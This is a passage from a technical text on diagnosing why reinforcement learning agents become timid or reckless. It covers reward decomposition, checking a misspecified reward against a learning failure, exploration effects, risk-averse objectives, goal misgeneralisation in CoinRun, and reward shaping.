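*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users follow up a suspicion about an agent by asking for specific clips, which a ready-made summary does not allow. The user describes how the clip should start and end, and gives a condition that must hold or change in between. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and searches recorded runs for matching clips. For a simulated car, a user could ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. For the corridor robot, a user could find back-and-forth movement by asking for clips in which the robot starts and ends on square 3 but leaves it in between.

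Amitai and colleagues asked 13 graduate students to work out what triggered a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash into other cars. The students saw two examples of the fault and guessed the trigger. To test their guesses, eight students then used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Each student gave a final answer, which earned 3 points if it named the exact trigger.

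| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the exact trigger in their first guesses, but three dropped it for a vaguer answer. They could not call up clips to test it, and one said that even 100 videos would not have helped. The clips also tended to show moments close to a crash, sometimes without the trigger.

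The students' accounts explain the result well, but the scores are weak evidence. The groups were tiny and started far apart, so chance alone could have brought them closer together. Amitai and colleagues say there were too few students to test the difference in first guesses.

ASQ-IT returns only clips that match the request, so a user who searches for the suspected trigger should also search for similar situations without it. One student searched for clips of the car above another car in any lane, then for clips of it in lane 2 in any position, and so narrowed the trigger down to the combination of lane and position. The system shows up to four random matches at a time. These can suggest a trigger, but to learn how often the fault follows it, the designer has to count all the matches in the recorded runs.

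Users are also limited to asking about features that someone has programmed in. In a separate test with 40 people recruited online, most learned to match requests to clips and descriptions, but several wanted to ask about speed and distance, which the menus did not offer.

### Splitting the expected return into parts

A clip of a robot standing still does not show what the robot stands to gain or lose. If the designer trains the agent to estimate each type of reward separately, the total estimate is the sum of the parts:

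Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c is a type of reward. A display can then show the parts as bars. For the corridor robot with a fall penalty of 100 and no discounting, the bars at the start would have these heights:

| Choice | Delivery | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bars show at a glance that the expected loss from falls outweighs the delivery.

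*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested such bars on 127 people with a driving game and 159 with Pacman. Participants had to say which of two rewards, such as speed or keeping to the right, mattered more to an agent. Some saw clips, and others saw still images with bars. In each group, half saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS had picked and half saw random ones.

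The bars improved people's answers in both games. Without bars, the HIGHLIGHTS clips did better than random clips only in Pacman. In the driving game, people with bars were right more often than people without them, but were no more confident or satisfied. A designer therefore has to test viewers to find out whether they have understood an agent, because asking how sure they feel is not enough.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a similar study with 124 people and a simple war game. The agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw reward bars, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before seeing it and, at the end, described how the agent made its decisions.

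People who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. But at three of the decision points, they made the worst predictions of any group. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Eight participants noticed what the researchers coded as the agent's "paranoia". After training, the agent apparently never attacked a friendly unit if it had another option, yet it predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies. One participant wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map full of friendly forts.

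All eight had seen the reward bars, which makes sense because the error was in the estimates and not in any visible attack. But about 60 people saw the bars, so most of them did not mention the error.

### Patterns named after disorders

The "paranoia" was an accident. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026), Hari Prasad set out to produce patterns named after psychiatric disorders, each by changing one reward term or the discount factor. Prasad trained agents in small grid worlds at four strengths of each change, usually with ten random seeds:

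| Name | Change | Measure | Standard agent | Strongest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for having threats in view | Choice of a valuable goal beside lava over a safer, lesser one | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty for having threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | Shrinking bonus for each return to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Penalty for each move forward | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
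| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of a near, small reward over a distant, larger one | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Addiction | Repeatable bonus on one square | Share of time on that square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Penalty on a square on the short route | Average distance from that square | 2.20 | 5.76 |

Agents predictably avoid what they lose points for, as Prasad says. The controls are more informative. Four kinds of agent had none of these changes: a standard one, one with random numbers among its inputs, one with a bonus for novelty, and one with the study's extra inputs (such as the share of threats in view) but no penalty. None developed the full anxiety pattern. However, the agents with the extra inputs chose the goal beside the lava only 53 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for agents with the weakest anxiety penalty. The second figure has an uncertainty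 of 18 percentage points, so the weakest penalty may have had no effect.

A further test kept the anxiety penalty the same size but broke its link to threats, for example by shuffling it between situations. Agents with the original penalty always avoided the goal beside the lava, while agents whose penalty was no longer linked to threats avoided it at most 20 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the avoidance came from penalising threats in view, and not just from the size of the penalty.

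Prasad's first two attempts to make agents check compulsively failed, but the third worked. The first penalised the agent for being undecided between actions, but this made it more decisive and it checked less. The second used a fixed checkpoint bonus, which agents either ignored or collected while doing nothing else. The third halved the bonus with each return to the checkpoint, so the total could never exceed twice the first bonus. Agents then checked more when the first bonus was larger, and most still finished their task except at the strongest setting.

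Prasad also places the patterns on a map with two axes, each scaled from −1 to 1, with the standard agent at (0, 0). The reward-approach axis runs from withdrawal to excessive pursuit of reward, and the threat-avoidance axis runs from seeking threats to avoiding them. Anxiety and post-traumatic stress are at (0, 1), depression is at (−1, 0), addiction is at (1, 0), impulsivity is at (0.6, 0), and checking is near the centre.

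Mania is at (1, −0.2), right beside addiction. Prasad describes it as the mirror image of anxiety, but anxiety is at (0, 1), so its mirror image would be at (0, −1). The reward-approach axis uses a different measure for each pattern, so some of the layout results from that choice. A statistical analysis without hand-picked axes did separate four of the patterns in one environment, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones.

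### For and against psychological words

A word like "anxious" summarises several observations and can suggest what to measure. Prasad took the anxiety test from research on people and animals that want something but have to approach a danger to get it. A designer who counted only completed tasks would have missed the pattern, because the anxious agents still completed theirs by going to the lesser goal. Prasad also chose the main measure for each disorder before running the experiments, which makes it harder to fit a label to whatever the agents do.

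Words like "timid" and "reckless" can also imply feelings or motives that nobody has shown the agent to have. Prasad calls the patterns "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences" and has not checked them against data from people or animals.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) defend using the word "intent" for agents that react to each situation without predicting what will follow. They start from a legal definition, under which people intend an outcome if they want it, believe their action might cause it, and act because of that belief. An agent's reward gives it something like a want, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to the reward. Ashton and Franklin admit that "belief" may be too strong a word here. They conclude that an agent has intent only when considered together with its training environment.

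On this view, a claim about intent can be checked. The CoastRunners boat earned points for hitting targets, so one can say that it intended to hit them. It earned nothing for catching fire, so the fires were side effects. Fear is harder to check in a similar way. A large expected penalty already explains why a robot keeps away from the stairs, and calling the robot afraid adds no further predictions.

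"Reckless" needs care for the same reason. In criminal law, recklessness is a degree of blame that depends on the person's state of mind, but calling an agent reckless implies neither blame nor a state of mind. A reader of an accident report could easily take the word in its legal sense.

The other difficulty is that the same word can describe behaviour with different causes. Prasad's "depressed" agents stopped moving forward because each move had a penalty. Before the main experiments, agents trained with common default settings also stopped moving forward in one environment and turned on the spot until time ran out, although their moves had no such penalty. In Frogger, the high-vision and fear-water agents both lost thousands of lives to the time limit, and a viewer might call both timid. The high-vision agent saw cars from too far away, while the fear-water agent had a huge penalty for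 drowning.

A name can also suggest the wrong cause. One driving agent in Septon and colleagues' study was called "Dazed and Confused", but its reward function favoured weaving by giving it 8 points for changing lanes, more than for anything else.

The name "fear-water" suggests that the 10,000-point penalty kept the frog out of the river, and Sequeira and Gervasio largely explain its behaviour that way. A rough calculation casts doubt on this explanation. The optimized agent completed 3.6 levels per game, with two lilypads per level, so it reached about 14,400 lilypads in 2,000 games. It lost 2,395 lives in the river, or about one for every six lilypads. An equally skilled frog with the larger penalty would still average (6/7) × 5,000 − (1/7) × 10,000, or about 2,900 points per crossing, ignoring discounting. The penalty could have deterred a beginner that drowned more often, but the low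 starting estimates may have mattered as much.

### A template for reports

A useful report describes the behaviour before naming it. It needs five items, filled in here for the fear-water agent:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | The frog is on the grass between the road and the river |
| Action | It does not cross the river on the logs |
| Frequency | It reached no lilypads in 2,000 games |
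| Comparison agent | An agent with the same eyesight, a river penalty of 200 and starting estimates of 5,000 reached about seven lilypads per game |
| Cost | It missed about 36,000 points per game and lost all three lives every time, compared with 1.7 lives for the other agent |

A description of an agent's behaviour should specify the situation precisely enough for someone else to find or recreate it. It should also give the frequency as a count out of a total, because "it often stops" could mean three times in five or three times in a thousand. The count should come from all the recorded runs, since clips that an algorithm picked for their importance are not a fair sample.

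A description of the harm a behaviour does should also report any harm it prevents. The fear-water agent avoided about 1.2 river deaths per game, but it lost more lives overall because it was hit by cars or ran out of time instead. Without that comparison, the absence of drownings might look like safe play.

The comparison agent should ideally differ from the fear-water agent in only one respect. Here it differs in two, the river penalty and the starting estimates, so we can call the fear-water agent timid but cannot tell which difference made it timid.

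## Finding out whether the reward or the learning is at fault

Watching an agent keep away from its goal does not show whether the cause is a misspecified reward or a learning failure. In a small environment, the designer can compute the best policy for the reward as written and compare it with the policy the agent learned.

### Comparing the learned policy with the best one

*Q-Learning Lab*, the classroom exercise in which students edit the reward for a pit, uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal, which has a reward of 10, is eight moves away in the bottom right corner. Two pits, each four moves from the start, end the episode and normally bring a penalty of 10. All other moves have a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

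When the pits' reward is +5, the agent heads for a pit. It did so with all ten random seeds, and every training episode ended in a pit. This looks like reward hacking, and the exercise's author at first read it that way. But from the start, the two routes are worth:

Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

Pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.00

Value iteration confirms that the best policy goes to the goal, so the fault was in the learning. The nearer pits had kept the agent from finding the goal.

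The two routes are worth the same when the pit's reward is 7.774. With a reward of 20, the pit is worth 16.86, and the best policy is to enter the nearest pit. The agent again did this with all ten seeds, but this time it had learned correctly and the reward was at fault.

The threshold depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the goal route is worth 9.3 and the pit route is worth the pit's reward minus 0.3, so the threshold would be 9.6. A designer who forgot about discounting would wrongly blame the learning for any pit reward between about 7.8 and 9.6. The calculation has to use the same discount factor, time limit and rule for ending episodes as the training.

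The comparison has four possible results:

| | Best policy does what the designer wants | Best policy does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned policy earns as much as the best one** | No fault | Misspecified reward |
| **Learned policy earns less** | Learning failure | Both |

The last case is easy to miss because the two faults can hide each other. With a fall penalty of 100, the corridor robot's best policy is to wait, but it may still cross if it has trained only briefly. Its designer would then be satisfied until further training made it timid.

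Comparing returns is safer than comparing individual actions, since a square often has several equally good moves. *Q-Learning Lab* counts a learned move as correct if it is any of the best moves for that square. With the usual rewards and 50,000 training episodes, 98.5 percent of the moves were correct. The rest were on squares that the agent seldom visited, where a wrong move has little effect on its return.

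### Substitutes for the best policy

In a larger environment, the designer can write a simple policy that behaves as intended, or record a person doing so, and add up the rewards it would earn. If this example earns more than the agent, the agent has not found the best policy, which is a learning failure. If it earns less, either the reward is misspecified or the example carries out the right behaviour poorly, so a better example is worth trying before changing the reward.

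For a corridor robot that waits, the obvious comparison is a script that always goes forward. With a fall penalty of 20, the script averages 7 points and the robot gets 0. Single runs of the script return either 10 or −20, with a standard deviation of 9, so 100 runs are more than enough to show the difference. The test is slower when a rare harm carries a large penalty. With a penalty of 100, the script averages −1 with a standard deviation of 33, and the designer would need more than 4,000 runs to tell that average from 0.

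A designer who also has a hidden performance score can train agents of different ability on the written reward and compare how the reward and the hidden score change. If the more capable agents earn more reward but have lower hidden scores, the reward is at fault. If both rise, the weaker agents had a learning problem. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) made this comparison with nine misspecified rewards in four environments. It also looked for sudden changes in behaviour as the agents' capacity increased. Where these occur, a designer who tests only one small agent could miss a fault that a larger agent would exploit.

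Some faults in the reward are visible before training. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots whose reward comes from a model that scores their behaviour from images. Training made the robots succeed more often, but also move the wrong object more often. The reward model still separated successes from failures, so neither its accuracy nor the success rate revealed the problem. The paper checks runs recorded before training to see whether the bad outcome has a higher average reward than the outcomes it competes with.

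The reason is that this kind of training keeps the new policy close to the initial one. In theory, the probability of each run under the best new policy is its initial probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β sets how close the policies must stay. Suppose 20 percent of the initial runs succeed and earn 0.9, another 20 percent move the wrong object and earn 0.6, and the remaining 60 percent achieve nothing and earn 0.1. With β = 0.5, successes rise to about 46 percent and wrong-object runs to about 25 percent. Wrong-object runs become more common, even though they earn less than successes, because they earn much more than the runs that achieve nothing, which make up most of the initial runs.

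Training for longer identifies the fault only if the agent improves, which shows that the learning was incomplete. If the agent does not improve, the reward may be at fault, or the agent may have stopped trying the actions it would have learned from.

### Learning while exploring

Most agents take some random actions during training in order to explore, and algorithms differ in how they treat these moves. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and Q-learning both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′, they update the estimate as follows:

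SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Since a′ is sometimes random, SARSA estimates the return of an agent that continues to move at random some of the time. Q-learning instead estimates the return if the agent chooses the best action from the next step onwards.

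The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task, on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start and the goal are in the two bottom corners, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1. Stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves.

When one action in ten was random, Q-learning learned to walk along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning had found the best policy but earned less reward than SARSA during training, because its random moves sometimes took it over the cliff.

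The difference comes from the squares along the edge. On the one that is ten moves from the goal, going forward is worth −10 if the agent makes no more mistakes. Going up or back is worth −12, and stepping off the cliff is worth −100 − 13 = −113. Q-learning values the square at −10. SARSA's average is

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−10 − 12 − 12 − 113) / 4 = −12.7

There are ten such squares, each with a similar loss, and the route along the top row is only four moves longer. The detour is better as long as the agent keeps making random moves.

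SARSA's caution is therefore a fault only if the finished agent will stop exploring. It would be sensible for a robot whose wheels slip as often as the agent moved at random in training. In a smaller example from University of British Columbia lecture notes (2021), a SARSA agent that follows its own estimates 80 percent of the time takes a safer route that avoids a penalty of 100. The "paranoia" that viewers noticed in a war-game agent also came from an algorithm that learns from its own exploratory moves.

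To test this explanation, the designer has to keep training the SARSA agent while reducing exploration. Switching exploration off after training is not enough, because the agent's estimates still include the earlier random moves. Slides from Tulane University, for example, set the share of random actions to 1/k, where k counts the rounds of training. On the cliff, both algorithms would then settle on the edge route. If an agent still keeps away from the edge, the cause is something else.

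Q-learning can learn even when the agent behaves very badly during training. On the *Q-Learning Lab* grid with its usual rewards, it found a route with the best possible return, 9.3, when every training move was random.

### Early bad luck

Suppose an agent can choose between attempting a task and an alternative worth 0 points. The attempt has a 5 percent chance of causing harm, which brings a penalty of 100 points, and otherwise earns 10. Its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the best policy is to try.

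One agent comes to harm once in its first five tries, so the risk seems to be 20 percent and the break-even penalty seems to be 40, although the true break-even penalty is 190. The attempt seems to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent stops before it can make the seven more safe tries in a row that would bring its average above zero.

About 23 percent of agents would be harmed at least once in their first five tries. Suppose an agent gives up as soon as its average return falls below zero. Under the larger penalty, a harm on any of the first ten tries would make it give up, so at least 40 percent of agents would do so. With a penalty of 20, a single harm makes an agent give up only if it happens on the first or second try, and about 10 percent would give up. Both penalties are far below the break-even penalty, so a larger penalty can make more agents timid without changing the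 best policy.

Denrell and March (2001) described the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They proposed that learning from experience can produce the aversion to risk and change that people and organisations often seem to show, which is usually attributed to their character or culture. Someone who overestimates an option discovers the mistake by continuing to choose it, but someone who underestimates it stays away and doesn't find out.

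A learner can underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example with payoffs that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7 percent of them are negative.

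The extra samples dilute good luck more than bad luck. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more that average zero lower the estimate to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more payoff of zero raises the estimate only to −2/3, or about −0.67.

In this example, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, and is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. Large penalties make returns more variable. In the task above, raising the penalty from 20 to 100 increases their standard deviation from about 6.5 to 24. Denrell's formula assumes normally distributed payoffs, so it does not give the size of the bias for this task. But he proves that taking more samples after better results biases the average downwards for any distribution of payoffs.

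More careful statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell shows that learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for the size of each sample, are right on average. But when the payoffs and initial beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still underestimate the payoff, while a minority overestimate it by enough to balance the errors. A designer who trains one agent is more likely to get one that underestimates.

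The effect can also produce aloofness. Denrell cites research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how far they can trust others. The robots that need a partner to open a door are in a similar position. After pushing alone a few times, a robot stays away and so never learns that its partner has become reliable.

To check whether bad luck is the cause, the designer can make the agent attempt the task a fixed number of times, regardless of its estimates, and let it learn from the results. If the agent was just unlucky, it should keep attempting the task once it is no longer forced to. The training records should also show that it stopped trying soon after an early harm, while agents trained with other random seeds continued.

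### Avoidance that outlasts its reason

Some agents store bad experiences separately from their other estimates, and these memories can affect them long after the danger has passed. Howard simulated this with a planner that looks for food on a ten-by-ten grid. The planner can see all the food but can't tell which is poisonous. After a bad meal, it leaves a trail of bad memories across some squares, which adds a penalty to later routes through them.

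In one example, the planner went to food five moves away when other food was four moves away. Remembered poison added 2.8 to the cost of the longer route, for a total of 7.8. At the same rate, the shorter route would have cost about 8.0, so the planner chose correctly according to its own costs.

In another example, the planner took 12 moves to reach food that was ten moves away. The same calculation gives about 20.2 for the chosen route and 19.4 for the shorter one, so the memory recorded in the log does not fully explain the choice. The planner may weight memories differently in different places. Howard gives only these two examples and does not report how often such detours occurred or how long they lasted. The planner also did not learn its policy from rewards, so the examples show a possible mechanism but not how common it is in reinforcement learning.

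*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) added a fear signal to an agent that had to find a goal along a pavement without stepping into the road. Stepping into the road ended the episode but brought no penalty, so the agent had little from which to learn that the road was dangerous. The researchers first trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of approaching the danger and 38 of moving in other directions. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last few observations were similar enough to the dangerous sequences.

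The threshold for "closely enough" ranged from 0.25, where a loose resemblance brought the penalty, to 0.95, where only a near match did. Episodes could last up to 150 steps:

| Fear signal | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 115 steps |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 steps |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 steps |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 steps |
| Earlier method, based on single images | 61 steps |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold makes the agent too cautious, while a high one makes it take more risks and find the goal more often. The results at 0.25 and 0.95 fit this, but episodes were longest at 0.60. The average reward from the goal was at most 0.001 at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for a method that started from a known good policy. The agents trained with these thresholds found the goal occasionally at best, so the experiment is better evidence that the signal changes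 how long agents survive than that any threshold balances safety and success.

The earlier method gave the agent a small penalty at every step. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the short episodes to this penalty, which made it best to end the episode quickly. The agent had the same incentive as the car that crashed because its goal was 40 steps away.

For an agent like this, the designer should compute two best policies, one for the task reward alone and one with the fear signal included. If the agent does badly compared with the first but well compared with the second, it has learned what its training rewarded, and the fear signal is at fault. More safe experience will not help if the network that produces the signal stays the same.

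Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, studies a similar conflict between learning from consequences and a learned reflex to withdraw from anything unpleasant. The reflex makes the learner safer but less efficient, and a reflex of constant strength also makes it sample its options unevenly. Mahajan proposes adjusting the strength of the reflex to how uncertain the outcome is, which would let caution fade as the learner gains experience.

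To test directly for lasting avoidance, the designer can remove the hazard and let the agent continue. If the agent still avoids the place, the designer can delete the stored memory or switch off the fear signal. If the avoidance then ends, the memory was the cause.

### Risk-averse objectives

So far, the best policy has meant the one with the highest expected return. Some algorithms instead give extra weight to bad outcomes. A common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.05, only the worst 5 percent count, while α = 1 gives the ordinary expected return.

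For the corridor robot with a fall penalty of 20, crossing has the following values:

| α | Which episodes count | CVaR of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 7 |
| 0.5 | The falls and 40 percent of all episodes that end in delivery | 4 |
| 0.3 | The falls and 20 percent that end in delivery | 0 |
| 0.2 | The falls and 10 percent that end in delivery | −5 |
| 0.1 | Only the falls | −20 |

Waiting has a value of 0 throughout, so it is the best policy whenever α is below 0.3. The break-even penalty drops from 90 at α = 1 to 10 at α = 0.2. A robot trained with α = 0.2 has learned the best policy for its objective, even though it gives up 7 points of expected return per episode. Judging it by expected return would wrongly suggest a learning failure, so the comparison with the best policy has to use the same objective as the training.

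A risk-averse agent can be hard to tell from one with pessimistic beliefs. Researchers ran into this problem when modelling how 26 mice explored an unfamiliar object. All the mice approached cautiously at first, keeping the tail behind the body. Twelve "brave" mice switched to confident approaches and later visited less often, while five "intermediate" mice switched but kept up their visits. The nine "timid" mice never switched.

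In the model, each mouse weighs a bonus for exploring against the chance that a predator will detect it, and believes that this chance rises the longer it stays. There was no predator. A high α and flexible beliefs about the danger fitted the brave mice, while a low α and pessimistic beliefs that changed slowly fitted the timid ones. Timid mice made only short visits, so they never gathered evidence that longer ones were safe, much like the agent that stopped after one harm in five tries.

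The data could not show whether timidity came from pessimistic beliefs or from risk aversion. Varying beliefs about the danger accounted for the whole range of behaviour even with α fixed at 1, whereas varying α with the same beliefs did not. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations, because in the model beliefs change with enough experience but risk aversion does not. If a mouse or an agent had to make many long visits, its pessimism should fade, while a strong enough aversion to the remaining risk would persist.

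Risk-averse training can also fail because of "blindness to success", which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes in algorithms that learn only from the worst episodes. Suppose a corridor robot waits in 80 of 100 episodes and crosses safely in the other 20. With α = 0.1, the algorithm learns only from the ten worst episodes. These all have the same return, 0, so they give it no direction in which to improve, and it ignores the 20 safe crossings. The policy can stay stuck even if a better one exists under the risk-averse objective. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) tries to solve this problem and points out that researchers often overlook it when they assume that returns vary continuously.

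The experiments in *ACReL* (2021) show that an agent can be too cautious even when its objective is not at fault. Two algorithms learned to cross a grid with lava, and both were slightly too cautious at both α = 0.01 and α = 1. At α = 1 the objective contains no risk aversion, so the extra caution must have come from learning. Some runs were still well short of the best policy after five million steps. An agent could first reach the goal only by chance, and the paper suggests that an unlucky one may have learned only to avoid the lava.

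Other measures of risk have stranger effects. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) tested an objective that subtracts a penalty when the reward at a given time step varies between episodes. The test grid gave a reward of 35 for reaching the goal, −35 for entering a hazard and −1 for every other step. Eight percent of moves were random, and an episode lasted at most 35 steps.

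With moderate risk aversion, the best policy was to go through a narrow gap between the hazards to the square next to the goal, then make two unnecessary moves before going in. Going straight in every time would earn the 35 points on the fourth step in most episodes and later in the rest, so the reward on that step would vary widely. The agent could reach the goal by the sixth step in almost every episode, so waiting until then made the rewards more predictable. An observer would call this agent hesitant, but Cacciamani and colleagues had computed the policy exactly, so the hesitation did not come from learning.

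Strong risk aversion made the agent reckless, although the objective was supposed to make it careful. The best policy was to enter a hazard immediately, which returned −35. Staying away from both the hazards and the goal for the whole episode would have returned −35 at best, and sometimes less because of random moves, so its return was more uncertain.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, found a related problem with penalising the variance of the return. On their grid, a policy that went to the dangerous squares as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that went to the goal as fast as possible. They therefore define risk as the probability of ever entering a dangerous state. A designer investigating a supposedly risk-averse agent should measure this probability directly, because low variance can mean that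 the agent comes to harm every time.

### A changed environment

An agent may also learn a good policy in training and then fail in a new environment. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of each level and must avoid lava and monsters to collect a coin, the only source of reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed randomly.

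In one of the new levels, the coin was near some monsters and the agent stayed on the left. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as "too afraid to go near the monsters", and apologise in a footnote for the human terms. They attribute this behaviour to the agent having learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Going right meant getting past the monsters, while an agent that aimed for the coin could have jumped straight to it and got its reward before they came near.

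The single level with the monsters would be weak evidence on its own, but the overall results support the same explanation. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the new levels, while a script that moved right, jumped right and moved down to the right in random order got it in 55.50 percent. With 50,000 levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In another level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it.

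They also let a second agent continue learning on the new levels without any reward from the game. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained on that reward and got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that used the average of the two rewards, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42 percent. The improvement suggests that the original agent was pursuing the wrong goal, though some of it may have come from the extra practice on the new levels.

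Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that it can happen even if the reward function is perfectly specified. In training, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the agent could not learn which one its designer wanted. The comparison with the best policy would have shown no fault on the training levels, so a designer has to repeat it in the environment where the agent fails.

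The designer can also change one feature of a failed level at a time, for example by moving the coin back to the right-hand end. If the agent then gets past the monsters, the coin's position matters. If it still stays on the left, the monsters are stopping it wherever the coin is.

### Matching causes to observations

Several of these causes can operate together, so finding one does not rule out the others.

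| Cause | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The best policy for the written reward behaves in the same unwanted way |
| Goal not found in training | The training records contain few or no arrivals, and a scripted route to the goal earns more than the agent |
| Learning while exploring | The agent goes closer to the hazard after further training with less and less exploration |
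| Early bad luck | The agent stopped trying soon after an early harm, and resumes for good after a fixed number of forced attempts |
| Lasting learned avoidance | The agent still avoids the place after the hazard has gone, but stops when the designer deletes the memory or fear signal |
| Risk-averse objective | The avoidance persists after many forced attempts, but disappears after retraining on expected return |
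| Changed environment | The agent does as well as the best policy in the training environment but not in the new one, under the same reward function |

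## Changing the training to correct the behaviour

A designer who knows why an agent behaves badly can change its training in several ways. The smallest change is to edit one number in the reward function, while others let a separate program overrule the agent. Almost any of these changes can replace the fault with its opposite.

### Resetting the rewards

The simplest way to fix a misspecified reward is to change one reward or penalty until the penalty is on the right side of the break-even point, then check the result with a penalty sweep.

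*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes two reward functions for a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The first function gave 30 points for an apple, 100 for winning by eating apples and nothing for cutting off the opponent, and the agent trained on it kept away from the other snake. The second gave 10 points for an apple and 100 for any win, and three agents trained on it concentrated on cutting off the opponent. The two functions were used on different maps, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

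If an agent idles because waiting carries no penalty, the designer can add a delay penalty, and a very small one may be enough. With a fall penalty of 100, the corridor robot loses 1 point on average by crossing but saves 45.2 steps of waiting, so any delay penalty above 1 / 45.2, or about 0.022 per step, makes crossing better. The delay penalty of 1 used earlier was about 45 times larger than necessary. With a fall penalty of 20 and a side passage, any delay penalty above about 0.71 makes the robot take the dangerous route, so a designer should start with a small one.

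A delay penalty also has to apply throughout the task. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trained a simulated taxi to collect a passenger and drive to a building. The rules forbade speeding, except when the taxi had a passenger in the evening and so counted as late. When the taxi lost 1 point for every slow step and 0.5 for every fast step, it scored 77 out of a possible 79. Alcaraz then removed the penalty for steps before the pick-up and added a bonus for collecting the passenger. The taxi now waited until evening to collect the passenger, so that it could speed afterwards. It looked hesitant, but it was following the best policy and broke no rule.

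### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress can help an agent that has not found its goal, but the agent can also learn to pursue those rewards instead of the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts the example of an agent that was rewarded for moving a simulated bicycle towards its destination and learned to ride in small circles.

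Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), usually higher for states closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor without discounting, the potential could be the robot's distance in squares from its starting point. Each move forward earns 1 point and each move back loses 1. A robot that goes back and forth between squares 1 and 2 gains nothing, whereas it collected 25 points when only forward moves counted.

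Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

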